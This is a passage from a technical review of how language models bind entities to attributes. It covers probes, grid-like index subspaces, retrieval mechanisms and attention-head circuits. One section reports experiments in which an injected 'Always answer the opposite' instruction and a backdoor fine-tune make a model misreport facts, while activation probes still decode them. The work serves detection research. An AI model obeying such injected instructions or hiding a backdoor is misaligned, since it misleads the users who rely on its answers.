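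Two comparisons support this result. A subspace found by gradient descent, the standard method, also using texts with two people, could exchange the first two people's bindings but not those of the second and third. Random subspaces of every size failed to exchange bindings without also exchanging the names or countries themselves.

The labels probably take up fewer than 50 directions. When Feng and colleagues used the subspace to score which words belonged together in a text with three people, the scores did not clearly separate the second person from the third, although swapping their labels had worked. They suspect that some of the 50 directions hold information unrelated to binding, which adds noise to the scores.

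They used the subspace to build propositional probes, which turn a model's activations on a text into statements such as "Greg lives in Peru". Each text describes two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food, so it contains six statements. The probes work in three steps.

1. Four simple classifiers go through the tokens and look for names, countries, foods and jobs. Each known word has a vector, the average activation for that word minus the average over all words of its kind. The classifier picks the word whose vector has the largest dot product with the activation, or reports nothing if every product is below a threshold.
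2. For each country, food or job that the classifiers find, the probe computes a binding score with every name in the text and keeps the name with the highest score.
3. The kind of attribute determines the statement. A country gives "lives in", a food gives "likes to eat" and a job gives "works as".

The binding score between tokens $s$ and $t$ is

$$d(Z_s, Z_t) = Z_s^\top\, U_{50}\, S_{50}^2\, U_{50}^\top\, Z_t$$

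where $Z_s$ and $Z_t$ are activations at layer 15 of 40, $U_{50}$ holds the 50 strongest directions and $S_{50}$ their strengths. Two activations score highly if they have similar components along the directions that matter for binding.

The table compares the probes with asking the model directly, one question per fact. Exact match is the share of texts for which the output contains all six true statements and no others. The Jaccard index is the number of correct statements divided by the number of distinct statements in the output and the true list combined. For example, if a probe assigns one of the six facts to the wrong person, the index is 5/7, or 0.71.

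| Text | Asking the model: Jaccard | Probes: Jaccard | Asking the model: exact match | Probes: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Templates, after an injected instruction | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| Short stories, after an injected instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
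| Stories in Spanish, after an injected instruction | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Stories in Spanish, model with a backdoor | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

When Feng and colleagues replaced the binding subspace with a random one of the same size, the Jaccard index on templates fell to 0.33. A probe would get this score if it found every word but assigned half of the facts to the wrong person. With six facts, 3 of the 9 distinct statements, predicted or true, would match. The subspace therefore supplies the pairing. Much of the loss on Spanish stories seems to come from the earlier step of finding the words, because the food classifier found exactly the right foods in only 58% of the stories.

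The vectors come from templates alone, but Feng and colleagues report choosing the classifiers' thresholds on held-out stories and translations, so the probes were partly tuned on the harder texts.

The last four rows show results when the model is made to answer wrongly. When the instruction "Always answer the opposite" was injected before the text, the model's answers became much worse, but the probes' statements barely changed. For the backdoor, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. The model then got every statement wrong, and the probes' Jaccard index fell from 0.78 to 0.68, so the fine-tuning also damaged some of what the probes read.

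The remaining test measured gender bias. A text might give a nurse and a CEO different countries of residence, then state that the person in the first country is male and the person in the second is female. Feng and colleagues asked the model for the CEO's gender and, separately, checked whether the binding score tied "CEO" to "male" or to "female". Both methods were more accurate when the text matched the stereotype, but the difference was much smaller for the binding score. They conclude that the bias acts both when the model binds the person to a gender and when it answers.

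These results support using the probes to detect when a model has read a text correctly but misreports it. The probes don't help when the text is false, since they would decode false statements as faithfully as true ones. They also cover only 131 words and three kinds of statement. The injected instruction was crude and did not dispute any fact in the text.

Feng and colleagues also found signs that order of mention affects the labels in the clauses. Longer descriptions between a name and its country did no harm, which fits position independence, but unusual orderings of the names and attributes did. The probes worked on all of these orderings except one, which Feng and colleagues call nested, and the model's own answers also became less reliable when the order was unusual. Order does not fully determine the labels, though, because phrases such as "the former" and "the latter" had the same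 labels as the people they referred to, whichever phrase came first. A later mention therefore seems to take the label that the person received when introduced.

### Two indices for texts with several relations

A single index per entity is enough when each entity has one attribute, but not for a text such as "Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm. Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin." If Austin and Berlin both carry only the label for "second person", the labels don't distinguish the city where Jose was born from the city where he lives. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, propose that each attribute has two indices, one for its entity and one for its relation, both numbered by order of first appearance in the text.

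| | Relation 1: born in | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: Sean | Phoenix (1, 1) | Perm (1, 2) |
| Entity 2: Jose | Austin (2, 1) | Berlin (2, 2) |

They call each combination a cell. Their main texts have three entities and four relations, so twelve cells. They wrote texts in five domains (countries, cities, jobs, objects and family or work relationships) and had GPT-4o-mini turn each into a short story, with 1,000 stories per domain. They studied Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

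To find where a model keeps the two indices, they collected the activations at the attribute tokens in layer 15 and fitted a partial least squares regression. Let $H$ be the matrix with one activation per row and $Y$ the matrix with the matching entity and relation indices. The method looks for a direction $w$ in activation space and a combination $c$ of the two indices that vary together as strongly as possible:

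$$\max_{\|w\| = \|c\| = 1} \operatorname{cov}(Hw,\, Yc)$$

It then repeats the search for further directions. Principal component analysis finds the directions with the most variation of any kind. Because partial least squares uses the indices from the start, it is better at finding a weak signal, but a good fit alone doesn't show that the model uses the directions.

Two to five directions were enough to predict both indices almost perfectly. The signal was strongest from about layers 10 to 20 and peaked near layer 15. When Dai and colleagues plotted the activations along the first two directions, the attributes formed a rough grid, with entities separated along one axis and relations along the other.

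The regression also predicted other rising sequences, such as 1, 3, 9, 27, in place of 1, 2, 3, 4, with slightly lower accuracy. They take this as evidence that the model stores the order of the cells rather than exact numbers. The test is weaker than it looks, because evenly spaced points on a straight line already account for 84% of the variance in 1, 3, 9, 27. The result fits a representation that preserves order, but it reveals little about the spacing.

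### Moving an attribute across the grid

Finding out whether the model uses the grid takes an intervention. Dai and colleagues sampled 10,000 points, spread evenly over the plane of the first two directions, and moved the activations of the attributes in 50 texts towards them. With $W$ the projection onto the plane and $p$ the target point, the edit is

$$h^* = h + \alpha W^\top (p - Wh)$$

After each move, the researchers recorded the score the model gave the attribute as an answer. The question gave an example of the relation instead of stating it: "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The model has to work out that Perm is where Sean lives and then find the city where Jose lives. If the question had been "Jose is now living in", the model could have found the same words in the text and copied what followed.

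The plane divided into regions, one for each pair of indices. Each attribute scored highest when its activation lay in the region for its own pair, and the score fell smoothly with distance from the region's centre. In some domains a few regions were missing, which Dai and colleagues attribute partly to keeping only two dimensions, because this made the scores of several attributes overlap.

Disturbing activations along these directions reduced accuracy steeply, while disturbing them along random directions, as a control, hardly changed it. The control shows that not every change of that size confuses the model, but it is fairly easy to pass, because a few random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are unlikely to affect anything the model needs for the task.

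Changing one index at a time gives stronger evidence, because it predicts a particular wrong answer. Dai and colleagues computed the average shift from one index to the next within the subspace,

$$s_{j \to j+1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(W h_{j+1}^{k} - W h_{j}^{k}\right)$$

and added it to the activation of a word in the question. Shifting the relation index of the example attribute should make the model answer with a different fact about the same entity. Shifting the entity index of the entity in question should give the same kind of fact about the next entity. In both cases, the score of the original answer fell and that of the predicted one rose, in all five domains. Editing the last token of the question had the same effect. They conclude that the model takes the relation index from the example and the entity index from the entity in question, combines them at the last token,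 and looks for the attribute with the same two indices.

### Order and meaning in the relation index

The relation index must depend partly on the meaning of the relation, not only on the attribute's position in its sentence. In another test, Dai and colleagues kept the first entity's facts in the original order and shuffled those of the second and third. A projection fitted to the shuffled texts still predicted the indices in the original texts with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of around 0.8, and the reverse also worked. So if the text says where Jose lives before where he was born, "lives in" keeps the index it received in the sentence about Sean. To assign that index, the model has to recognise that the two sentences express the same relation.

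They tested whether meaning matters with texts about jobs that give each person four relations, some of them similar. In one version, Bob works as a coach and serves as an editor, but hates being a guard and dislikes being a student, so the first two relations are similar and so are the last two. In other versions, the first three or the last three relations were similar. Attributes with similar relations had similar activations in the subspace, and the boundary between groups of activations shifted with the boundary in meaning. If only position mattered, the pattern would have been the same in every version. The relation axis therefore reflects both order and meaning, whereas in Feng and Steinhardt's original account the labels carried no content.

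The claim that the grid has the same structure across domains has weaker support. A projection fitted to texts about cities, for instance, often predicted the indices poorly in texts about jobs. Dai and colleagues improved the predictions by first adding a translation vector, the average difference between the two domains for the same cell:

$$\Delta^{(i,j)} = \mathbb{E}\left[h_{c_1}^{(i,j)} - h_{c_2}^{(i,j)}\right]$$

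They see this as evidence that the grids differ in location but share a structure. However, the formula gives every cell its own vector. Adding that vector to the activations of cell $(i,j)$ in domain $c_2$ makes their average equal to that of the same cell in $c_1$, whatever the relationship between the domains, so the projection fitted to $c_1$ will put the centre of every cell in the right place. Choosing the vector also requires already knowing the cell, which the projection is supposed to identify. Dai and colleagues found that the vectors alone sometimes predicted the indices better than the unshifted activations did, and they accept that the vectors may contain index information. Using one vector for all twelve cells would be a more demanding test.

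The evidence that the grid is robust is better within a domain. The fit stayed at an $R^2$ of about 0.95 across 13 variations in which entities had which relations. It also held when at least one other entity came between two mentions of the same one. On Re-DocRED, a collection of real documents with marked relations, the fit was better for documents that resembled those used to fit the projection. This result and the translation experiment suggest that the grid is easy to find in familiar kinds of text, but that researchers don't yet have one projection that finds it everywhere.

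Dai and colleagues also repeated the gender-bias test on Tulu-2-13b, predicting the entity index from the activation at "male" or "female". Their predictions were correct for 95% of texts that matched the stereotype and 94% of texts that went against it. They estimated the corresponding figures from the earlier chart as 93% and 83% for the propositional probes, and 100% and 56% for asking the model directly. However, they fitted their projection to texts with the same sentence pattern as the test texts but different words, while Feng and colleagues derived their subspace from simple sentences about where people live. The higher score may therefore come from the closer match between training and test texts rather than from using a grid.

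### Labels that link pictures to words

Models that take both images and text have to connect an object in a picture with the words that describe it. Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025), in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, tested whether a model uses binding IDs to do this. They used synthetic images of three-dimensional objects and had the model match each object to its description in the text. They found that the model gives each object a distinct binding ID, shared by its image tokens and the words that refer to it.

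The label may encode something different for images than for text. A text introduces its entities one after another, so order of mention is a convenient way to number them, while a picture shows its objects all at once. Assouel, Campbell and Webb found that vision-language models use spatial indices, which fits this difference because location can distinguish objects that appear together.

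## Retrieving the answer by position, by word or by pointer

If a label mostly records order of mention, a model could answer a question about Bob by working out that Bob belongs to the second group and fetching the second country. Until 2025 this was the prevailing account of the lookup, but the evidence came from short lists. Feng and Steinhardt used two or three pairs, and Dai and colleagues used seven. In the latter study, some edits made the model answer with the object next to the predicted one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that retrieval by order works well at the two ends of a list and badly in the middle, where models rely more on two other methods.

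### Three mechanisms and one patch

Their texts look like "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question that names one item of a group and asks for another. A model could find the answer to "What does Tim love?" in three ways.

- The positional mechanism stores the ordinal index of the group that contains the queried word, here 4, and retrieves the answer from the fourth group. "Positional" refers to the order of the groups, not to token position.
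- The lexical mechanism stores the queried word, "Tim", and retrieves the answer from the group that contains it.
- The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer. The pointer comes from the token "tea" and leads back to it, so the model can find "tea" wherever it stands in the list.

All three mechanisms lead to "tea", so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used. Activation patching can distinguish them if a second text, the source, arranges the same words differently.

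| Group | Original text | Source text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Right answer | tea | pie |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues patch only the residual stream at the last token, at a layer where the model has gathered what it needs for the lookup but has not yet retrieved the answer. The model's new answer depends on what was in the vector copied from the source text.

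- If it held an ordinal index, the index is 2, because Ann's group comes second in the source text. The second group of the original text gives "jam".
- If it held the word "Ann", the model looks for Ann's group in the original text and finds "ale".
- If it held a pointer to "pie", the model finds "pie" in Pete's group.
- If it held nothing that matters for the lookup, the answer is still "tea".

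In the actual experiments, the lists had 20 groups, and the group that each mechanism picked out could be anywhere from first to last.

### Why some questions need a pointer

In "Tim loves tea", attention can carry the name "Tim" forward to the token "tea". To answer "What does Tim love?", the last token can then attend to the item marked with "Tim". This lexical mechanism has nothing to match for the question "Who loves tea?", because information flows only forward and the token "Tim" can't hold the later word "tea".

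The reflexive mechanism gets around this in three steps.

1. The model forms a pointer at "Tim" that identifies that token, and attention copies the pointer forward to "tea".
2. When "tea" appears again in the question, it attends to the earlier "tea" and picks up the pointer.
3. The last token takes the pointer from the question and uses it to find "Tim".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the second step in Gemma-2-2b by blocking attention between chosen tokens. When the answer came first in its group, stopping the queried word from attending to its earlier mention and the token right after that mention in layers 8 to 12 cut accuracy to 6%. When the answer came second, accuracy was still 90% even if the queried word could not attend to any item in the list at any layer. This is what we would expect if the lexical mechanism can take the word straight from the question, while the pointer has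 to come from the list.

When the model answers "pie", the original patch doesn't show whether the saved vector held a pointer to "pie" or the answer itself, already retrieved. To tell these apart, the researchers changed the source text so that its answer was a word missing from the original, such as "cod". The model should then say "cod" if the vector already held the answer, whereas a pointer would have nothing to match in the original.

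In Gemma-2-2b, patching at the usual layer often produced the source answer when that word was in the original text, but not when it was absent. This could also happen if the model suppressed any word that the text doesn't contain. However, the same patch one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, did produce the absent word, so the model was not suppressing it. Blocking attention from the last token to the answer's token showed the same difference between the two layers.

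In the missing-word test, the pointer and the queried word had nothing to match, so the model fell back on the less precise ordinal index, and its answers scattered around the group at that index.

### The middle of a long list

With 20 groups, Gemma-2-2b's answers followed the positional mechanism almost entirely when the patched index was at the beginning or end of the list. In the middle of the list, that mechanism accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the model relied more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. In groups of three items, it relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the question asked for the first item, mainly on the lexical mechanism when it asked for the last, and on both when it asked for the second.

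Some answers matched none of the three predictions, but they clustered near the group with the patched index and became rarer with distance from it. The model seems to locate the group only approximately, and in the middle of the list it is often off by a few places. Activations of neighbouring groups overlap there, which makes their indices hard to tell apart.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians. They ran the full set of ten tasks on only two of these models, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-7B. The pattern was consistent across these tests, although the positional mechanism was stronger in larger Qwen models.

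Adding groups to a list also makes the text longer, so either the number of groups or the length could have caused the decline in the middle. To separate the two, the researchers padded lists of 3 to 19 groups with filler sentences until each text was as long as one with 20 groups. The results stayed close to those for unpadded lists with the same number of groups, so the number of groups matters more than the length of the text, at least at these lengths.

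This helps explain why earlier studies found a single mechanism. In a list of two groups, each group is at an end, where retrieval by order works best. Feng and Steinhardt rejected the idea that a country's activation contains the name of the person who lives there, because patching the country did not disturb the model's answer about Alice. The lexical mechanism brings back a version of this idea. Both findings can be right if the stored name contributes too little to matter with two pairs but contributes more when the order becomes unreliable.

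A blurred index need not cause frequent errors, because the mechanisms all point to the same group in an ordinary prompt. The patch deliberately makes them conflict. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism agree with one of the others, Gemma-2-2b consistently gave the answer they agreed on.

Recall eventually fails as lists grow. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, listed pairs of entities and tasks, added distracting text and asked for one entity's task. They measured the number of pairs at which recall fell halfway from its level with one pair to chance. Across 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters, this number ranged from 3 to 24, the most the test allowed. In the Pythia family it stayed between 3 and 6 from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, while in Qwen2.5 it rose from 3 at 500 million parameters to 24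 at 3 billion, then fell to 16 at 7 billion. These behavioural measurements show that the limit varies widely, but not which mechanism fails.

### A formula that combines the three

To describe how the mechanisms combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula to the model's outputs. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms pick out after a patch. The score of the candidate answer in group $i$ is

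$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma$$

The first term is a Gaussian, a bell curve centred on the group with the patched index. Its width $\sigma$ depends on that group's position among the $n$ groups. The other two terms are one-hot, so each raises the score of only one group. The weights $w_{\text{lex}}$ and $w_{\text{ref}}$ have a separate value for each position in the list, while $w_{\text{pos}}$ is a single number. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

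The width sets both the height and the spread of the bell curve, which gets lower as it gets wider. With a width of 1, the curve is 0.40 high at its centre and 0.004 at the group three places away. With a width of 3, those heights are 0.13 and 0.08. The formula can therefore reproduce the weak, spread-out influence of order in the middle of the list without a separate weight for each position. In the fitted version, the curve is narrow for the first groups, widens towards the middle and narrows again at the end.

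The data came from Gemma-2-2b on the music task. For each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, the researchers ran 150 patches and averaged the resulting probabilities over the 20 candidate answers. They fitted the formula on 70% of the combinations and split the rest between validation and testing. Their score is the Jensen–Shannon similarity between the formula's distribution $p$ and the model's distribution $q$:

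$$\text{JSS}(p,q) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}D(p\,\|\,m) - \tfrac{1}{2}D(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, in bits. The similarity is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. The table shows the scores for questions about the first, second and third item of a group.

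| Terms in the formula | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with the model's measured positional scores instead of a Gaussian | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| All three, with an exact index instead of a Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Gaussian and reflexive | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Gaussian and lexical | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Gaussian only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
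| Lexical and reflexive | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Exact index only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Uniform guess | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula has an average similarity of 0.95. The older account, in which the model always retrieves from the group with the patched index, averages 0.44, below the 0.50 for spreading the probability evenly. The older account scores low because it puts all the probability on one group. If the model gives that group 20%, for example, the similarity is only 0.39.

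Much of the gap between 0.44 and 0.95 comes from allowing the index to blur, since a Gaussian alone averages 0.76. The gap therefore makes the lexical and reflexive mechanisms look more important than they are. Those two terms matter where the patching experiments suggested they would. For questions about the first item, removing the lexical term lowers the score by 0.01 and removing the reflexive term lowers it by 0.26. For the third item, the drops are 0.19 and 0.02 respectively. The formula scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on a sports task and on Qwen2.5-7B. An exact index alone scored between 0.51 and 0.57 on Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that the larger model depends more on order.

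The 95% agreement reported in the abstract measures how closely the formula's output matches the model's average output over 150 patched prompts, counting only the candidates in the list. It is not the share of individual answers that the formula predicts correctly. For 20 groups the formula has 44 adjustable numbers, and the test combinations come from the same task and the same list positions as the training ones. The high score therefore shows that the formula summarises the model's behaviour well in that setting, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen in a new one.

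The formula also leaves out interactions that the researchers saw between the mechanisms. When the lexical and positional mechanisms pointed to nearby groups, the lexical peak grew and the positional one shrank. When the lexical and reflexive mechanisms pointed to nearby groups, the lexical peak shrank. A sum of three terms can't represent these interactions, but it still fits the averages well.

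A good fit also doesn't identify the circuit, because the same distribution of answers could come from three separate groups of attention heads or from one group that compares several kinds of information at once. Swapping vectors at the list items, instead of at the last token, did show that the items carry all three signals, the reflexive one in layers 6 to 12 of Gemma-2-2b and the other two in layers 12 to 19. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* comes closer to describing the comparison itself. The binding subspaces it finds include one for order and another, with more dimensions, for the queried word. Identifying the heads that do the lookup takes other experiments.

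### Filler, phrasing and prompts

All of these texts are templates. In one test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to make them more natural by picking each group's wording at random from 12 variants, such as "is stored in", "was left in" and "ended up in". The pattern stayed the same in both models they tested.

In the other, they put filler between the groups, drawn from 1,000 sentences that mention nothing a model would need to track, such as "this is a known fact". Gemma-2-2b's behaviour on the boxes task hardly changed as the text grew to about ten times its original length. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one accounted for a slightly larger share of answers, even though the index became less precise. At 10,000 tokens, or 500 between neighbouring groups, the model had almost no usable index for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The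 index was better in the second half.

They suggest that this could explain the "lost in the middle" effect, the tendency of language models to miss information in the middle of a long text. The experiment only partly supports this, because it covers one small model and the weak region begins right after the first group rather than around the middle.

Filler also doesn't make a text hard in the way ordinary prose is. Dai and colleagues note that this work leaves open whether the same mechanisms operate across several sentences, where one entity can have many relations. The prompt may matter too. In Gemma models, Tang and colleagues found that a sentence removing an object from one box also lowered the scores of objects in other boxes, with a spread across positions much like the blurred index. The spread mostly disappeared when they put two worked examples before the text.

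### Architectures that rely less on order

All nine models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied use rotary position embeddings in every attention layer. Many newer models handle position differently from layer to layer. For example, they may vary the rotation speed, or limit some layers to a window of nearby tokens and omit positional encoding from the layers that see the whole text. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) call these designs hybrids and run the same patching test, with lists of 20 groups, on 13 conventional models and nine hybrids from eight families.

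They summarise each model by the ratio of its positional answers to its lexical and reflexive answers combined, $r_{\text{pos}} = P/(L+R)$. Every conventional model scored at least 0.59, and the positional mechanism had the largest share of answers. Every hybrid scored at most 0.53, and the lexical or the reflexive mechanism had the largest share. The positional share of classified answers ranged from 22% in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 4 to 65% in Qwen2.5-72B. The gap between the groups is narrow, though, and model families differ in much more than their positional encoding.

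Enouen and Galhotra therefore compared three versions of a 665-million-parameter model that another team had trained with the same settings. The first used rotary embeddings in every layer. The second alternated between full attention and a 128-token window, with rotary embeddings still in every layer. The third also alternated, but only its windowed layers had rotary embeddings. On the boxes task, the three versions had ratios of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.14 after training on texts of up to 16,000 tokens, and 0.26, 0.27 and 0.13 after further training on texts twice as long. The window alone did not reduce the use of order, but removing positional encoding from the full-attention layers roughly halved the ratio.

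Even the conventional version of this small model retrieved 57% of its answers lexically and only 18% positionally, which Enouen and Galhotra attribute to a lexical bias in the boxes task. The experiment shows that positional encoding changes the mix of retrieval mechanisms, but it doesn't show a model switching from mainly positional to mainly lexical retrieval.

The version with positional encoding only in the windowed layers did better than the conventional one at finding several pieces of information in a long text and at answering questions about it, but worse when it had to tell apart similar keys in the text. The weaker result with similar keys is consistent with a model that relies on the content of the words, because order can separate two items whose wording is nearly the same.

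### What training on images changes

Training data can change the mixture without any change in architecture. Developers build vision-language models by adding an image encoder to a language model and training it further. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Seeing to Generalize* that the resulting models sometimes do better than the original language model on text-only tasks. To find out why, they trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on a small puzzle.

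In one task, a text lists coloured shapes, such as "red circle, green triangle", and then assigns an item to each shape, such as item A to the circle. The question gives a colour and asks for the item, so the model has to link "red" to "circle" and then "circle" to item A. Training texts listed at most eight shapes. The model reached perfect accuracy on these but averaged 37.2% on longer lists.

Buzeta and colleagues then trained the same model on pictures of the shapes in place of the written list, still with at most eight, and afterwards brought the text back. Accuracy on longer written lists rose to 69.5%. The patching test gave almost exclusively positional answers before the pictures and mostly lexical ones after them. (They call the lexical mechanism "symbolic", since a picture contains no words.)

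Blocking attention and training probes revealed which tokens exchange information in each case. In the text-only model, the question's "red" matches "red" in the list and stores its index, 1. Separately, "circle" in the part that assigns items matches "circle" in the list and also stores 1, and item A copies the index from it. The last token then retrieves the item with index 1. The model never combines the colour and the shape, and a probe could not read the colour from the shape's activation. This method fails when a longer list requires an index that did not occur in training.

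After training on pictures, "circle" in the list takes in "red" from the word before it. Some of the trained models then pass "red" on to item A, so the last token can look for an item marked "red". In others, "red" in the question finds the shape marked "red", and the last token looks for the item marked "circle". The mechanism a model learned varied with the random seed and the image encoder. Neither mechanism depends on the length of the list.

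Buzeta and colleagues propose that pictures cause the switch because a red circle can appear anywhere in an image, so its position doesn't help the model find the answer. A simpler explanation is that pictures take up many tokens, so the switch might come from training on longer sequences. To test this simpler explanation, they put 100 noise tokens, which the model could not attend to, between the pairs of a written list.

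| Training | Accuracy on lists longer than those in training | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 37.2% | positional |
| Text with noise tokens | 57.5% | mostly positional, some lexical |
| Pictures, then text | 69.5% | lexical |
| Pictures, then text with noise tokens | 83.6% | lexical |

Longer sequences helped, but less than the pictures did. However, the models in the table also differed in their earlier training. According to the paper's appendix, the models trained on pictures had first gone through the noise training and then a simpler written task that asked directly for the shape of a given colour, whereas the model in the second row had only the noise training. The simpler task rewards linking a colour to its shape, so it may have contributed to the switch. The layout of the pictures is a plausible explanation, but the experiment does not isolate its effect.

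Buzeta and colleagues ran a further test at full size on the released Qwen models, comparing three generations of text models with their vision-language versions on written lists of up to 400 facts about where people live. The direct question names a person and asks for the city. The indirect question names a food and asks where the person who likes it lives. The table gives the average accuracies, from a workshop version of the paper, and the ratio of lexical to positional answers in the patching test.

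| Qwen generation | Direct question: text model / vision model | Indirect question: text model / vision model | Lexical-to-positional ratio: text model / vision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.5% / 95.2% | 30.6% / 30.8% | 1.38 / 1.50 |
| 2.5 | 96.6% / 97.7% | 34.5% / 39.9% | 1.22 / 1.28 |
| 3 | 99.0% / 99.2% | 48.2% / 63.5% | 1.82 / 2.46 |

In all three generations, the vision model has a higher ratio and higher accuracy than the text model. The gains in the ratio and in accuracy on the indirect question are by far the largest in Qwen 3. Its gain on the direct question is the smallest of the three, but its text model already scored 99.0% on that question. Ratio and accuracy are only loosely related in the other two generations. The ratio rose by 0.12 in Qwen 2 while accuracy on the indirect question barely changed, and by only 0.06 in Qwen 2.5 while accuracy rose by about five points.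 With three pairs of models, it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the change in mechanism.

The ratios also depend on how researchers measure them. Buzeta and colleagues found more lexical than positional answers in the text-only versions of Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, whereas Enouen and Galhotra found that the positional mechanism had the largest share in both families. Both teams used the same kind of patch, but Enouen and Galhotra pooled 29 tasks, while Buzeta and colleagues took the ratio at the layer where the patch had the greatest effect. Such differences probably explain the disagreement. The ratios are useful for comparing models within one set of experiments, but not as fixed properties of a model.

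## The attention heads that write and read bindings

Patching the last token shows what information a model uses to look up an answer, but not how that information got there, which requires following it through the attention heads. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) traced these heads for one kind of question in LLaMA-7B.

### One question through LLaMA-7B

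Each text puts seven objects in seven boxes and then begins a sentence about one of the boxes: "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ... Box F contains the". The description mentions each object before its box, but the unfinished sentence mentions the box first, so the model can't complete it by finding the same sequence of words earlier in the text and copying what followed.

The researchers worked backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a text with different objects, labels and question, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They kept the heads with the largest effects, then searched in the same way for the heads that influenced those. This gave four groups of heads, listed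 here in the order information flows through them, with layers counted from 0.

| Group | Heads | Layers | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | 8–12 | "F" in the description | Attend to the words of their own clause |
| Position detectors | 20 | 1–13 | "F" in the question | Work out the place of the right object |
| Position transmitters | 7 | 11–19 | Last token | Bring that place to the last token |
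| Value fetchers | 40 | 14–29 | Last token | Attend to "apple" and copy it |

In the example, the structure readers collect information about the first clause at its "F" token. The position detectors attend from the "F" in the question to that token and read the information stored there. The position transmitters carry the result to the last token, where it shapes the queries of the value fetchers so that they attend to "apple". The value fetchers copy the word directly from its own token, not through either "F".

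To test what each group of heads carries, Prakash and colleagues patched head outputs between texts with different answers. In one text, a document is in Box X, a pot is in Box Y and a cross is in Box Z, and the model must say what is in Box X. In the other, a book is in Box A, a cup is in Box B and a computer is in Box C, and the model must say what is in Box C. If the heads carry the object's place in the order, patching their outputs from the second text into the first should make the model answer "cross", the third object in the first text. They used similar pairs to test whether the heads carry the object itself or the box's label.

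All 40 value fetchers carried the object, while 14 of the 20 position detectors and 5 of the 7 position transmitters carried its place. The structure readers responded to none of the tests, so the researchers named them after their attention pattern. Since all the clauses have the same form, the tests can't distinguish an object's token position from its ordinal index. Later filler experiments by Dai and colleagues on Llama2-7B favour the index.

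### How much of the model's ability the circuit accounts for

This circuit contains 67 different heads out of the model's 1,024. It is usually described as having 72 because that figure counts each head once for every token at which it acts, and four heads appear in more than one group. The researchers started with 90 and removed those that contributed least.

They then replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average. The circuit alone answered 66% of questions correctly, the same as the whole model, and chance is 14%. Random circuits of the same size scored about zero. The ratio of the circuit's accuracy to the model's is called faithfulness, and here it is 1.0. The test left all the fully connected layers in place, so it measures only how few heads are enough.

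The 72 heads are sufficient for the task, but other heads can also do it. With the value fetchers removed, the full model still answered 19% of questions correctly, while the circuit answered 0%. With the position transmitters removed, the full model answered 23% correctly and the circuit 2%. The researchers suggest that some of the difference comes from backup heads, which contribute only when the usual heads are missing.

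### What fine-tuning changed

The researchers also tested three fine-tuned versions of the model. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on user conversations, and Goat-7B on arithmetic using LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to the weights. FLoat-7B, which Dai and colleagues also used, was fine-tuned on the same arithmetic data without LoRA.

| Model | Whole model | LLaMA-7B's circuit alone | Faithfulness |
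|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

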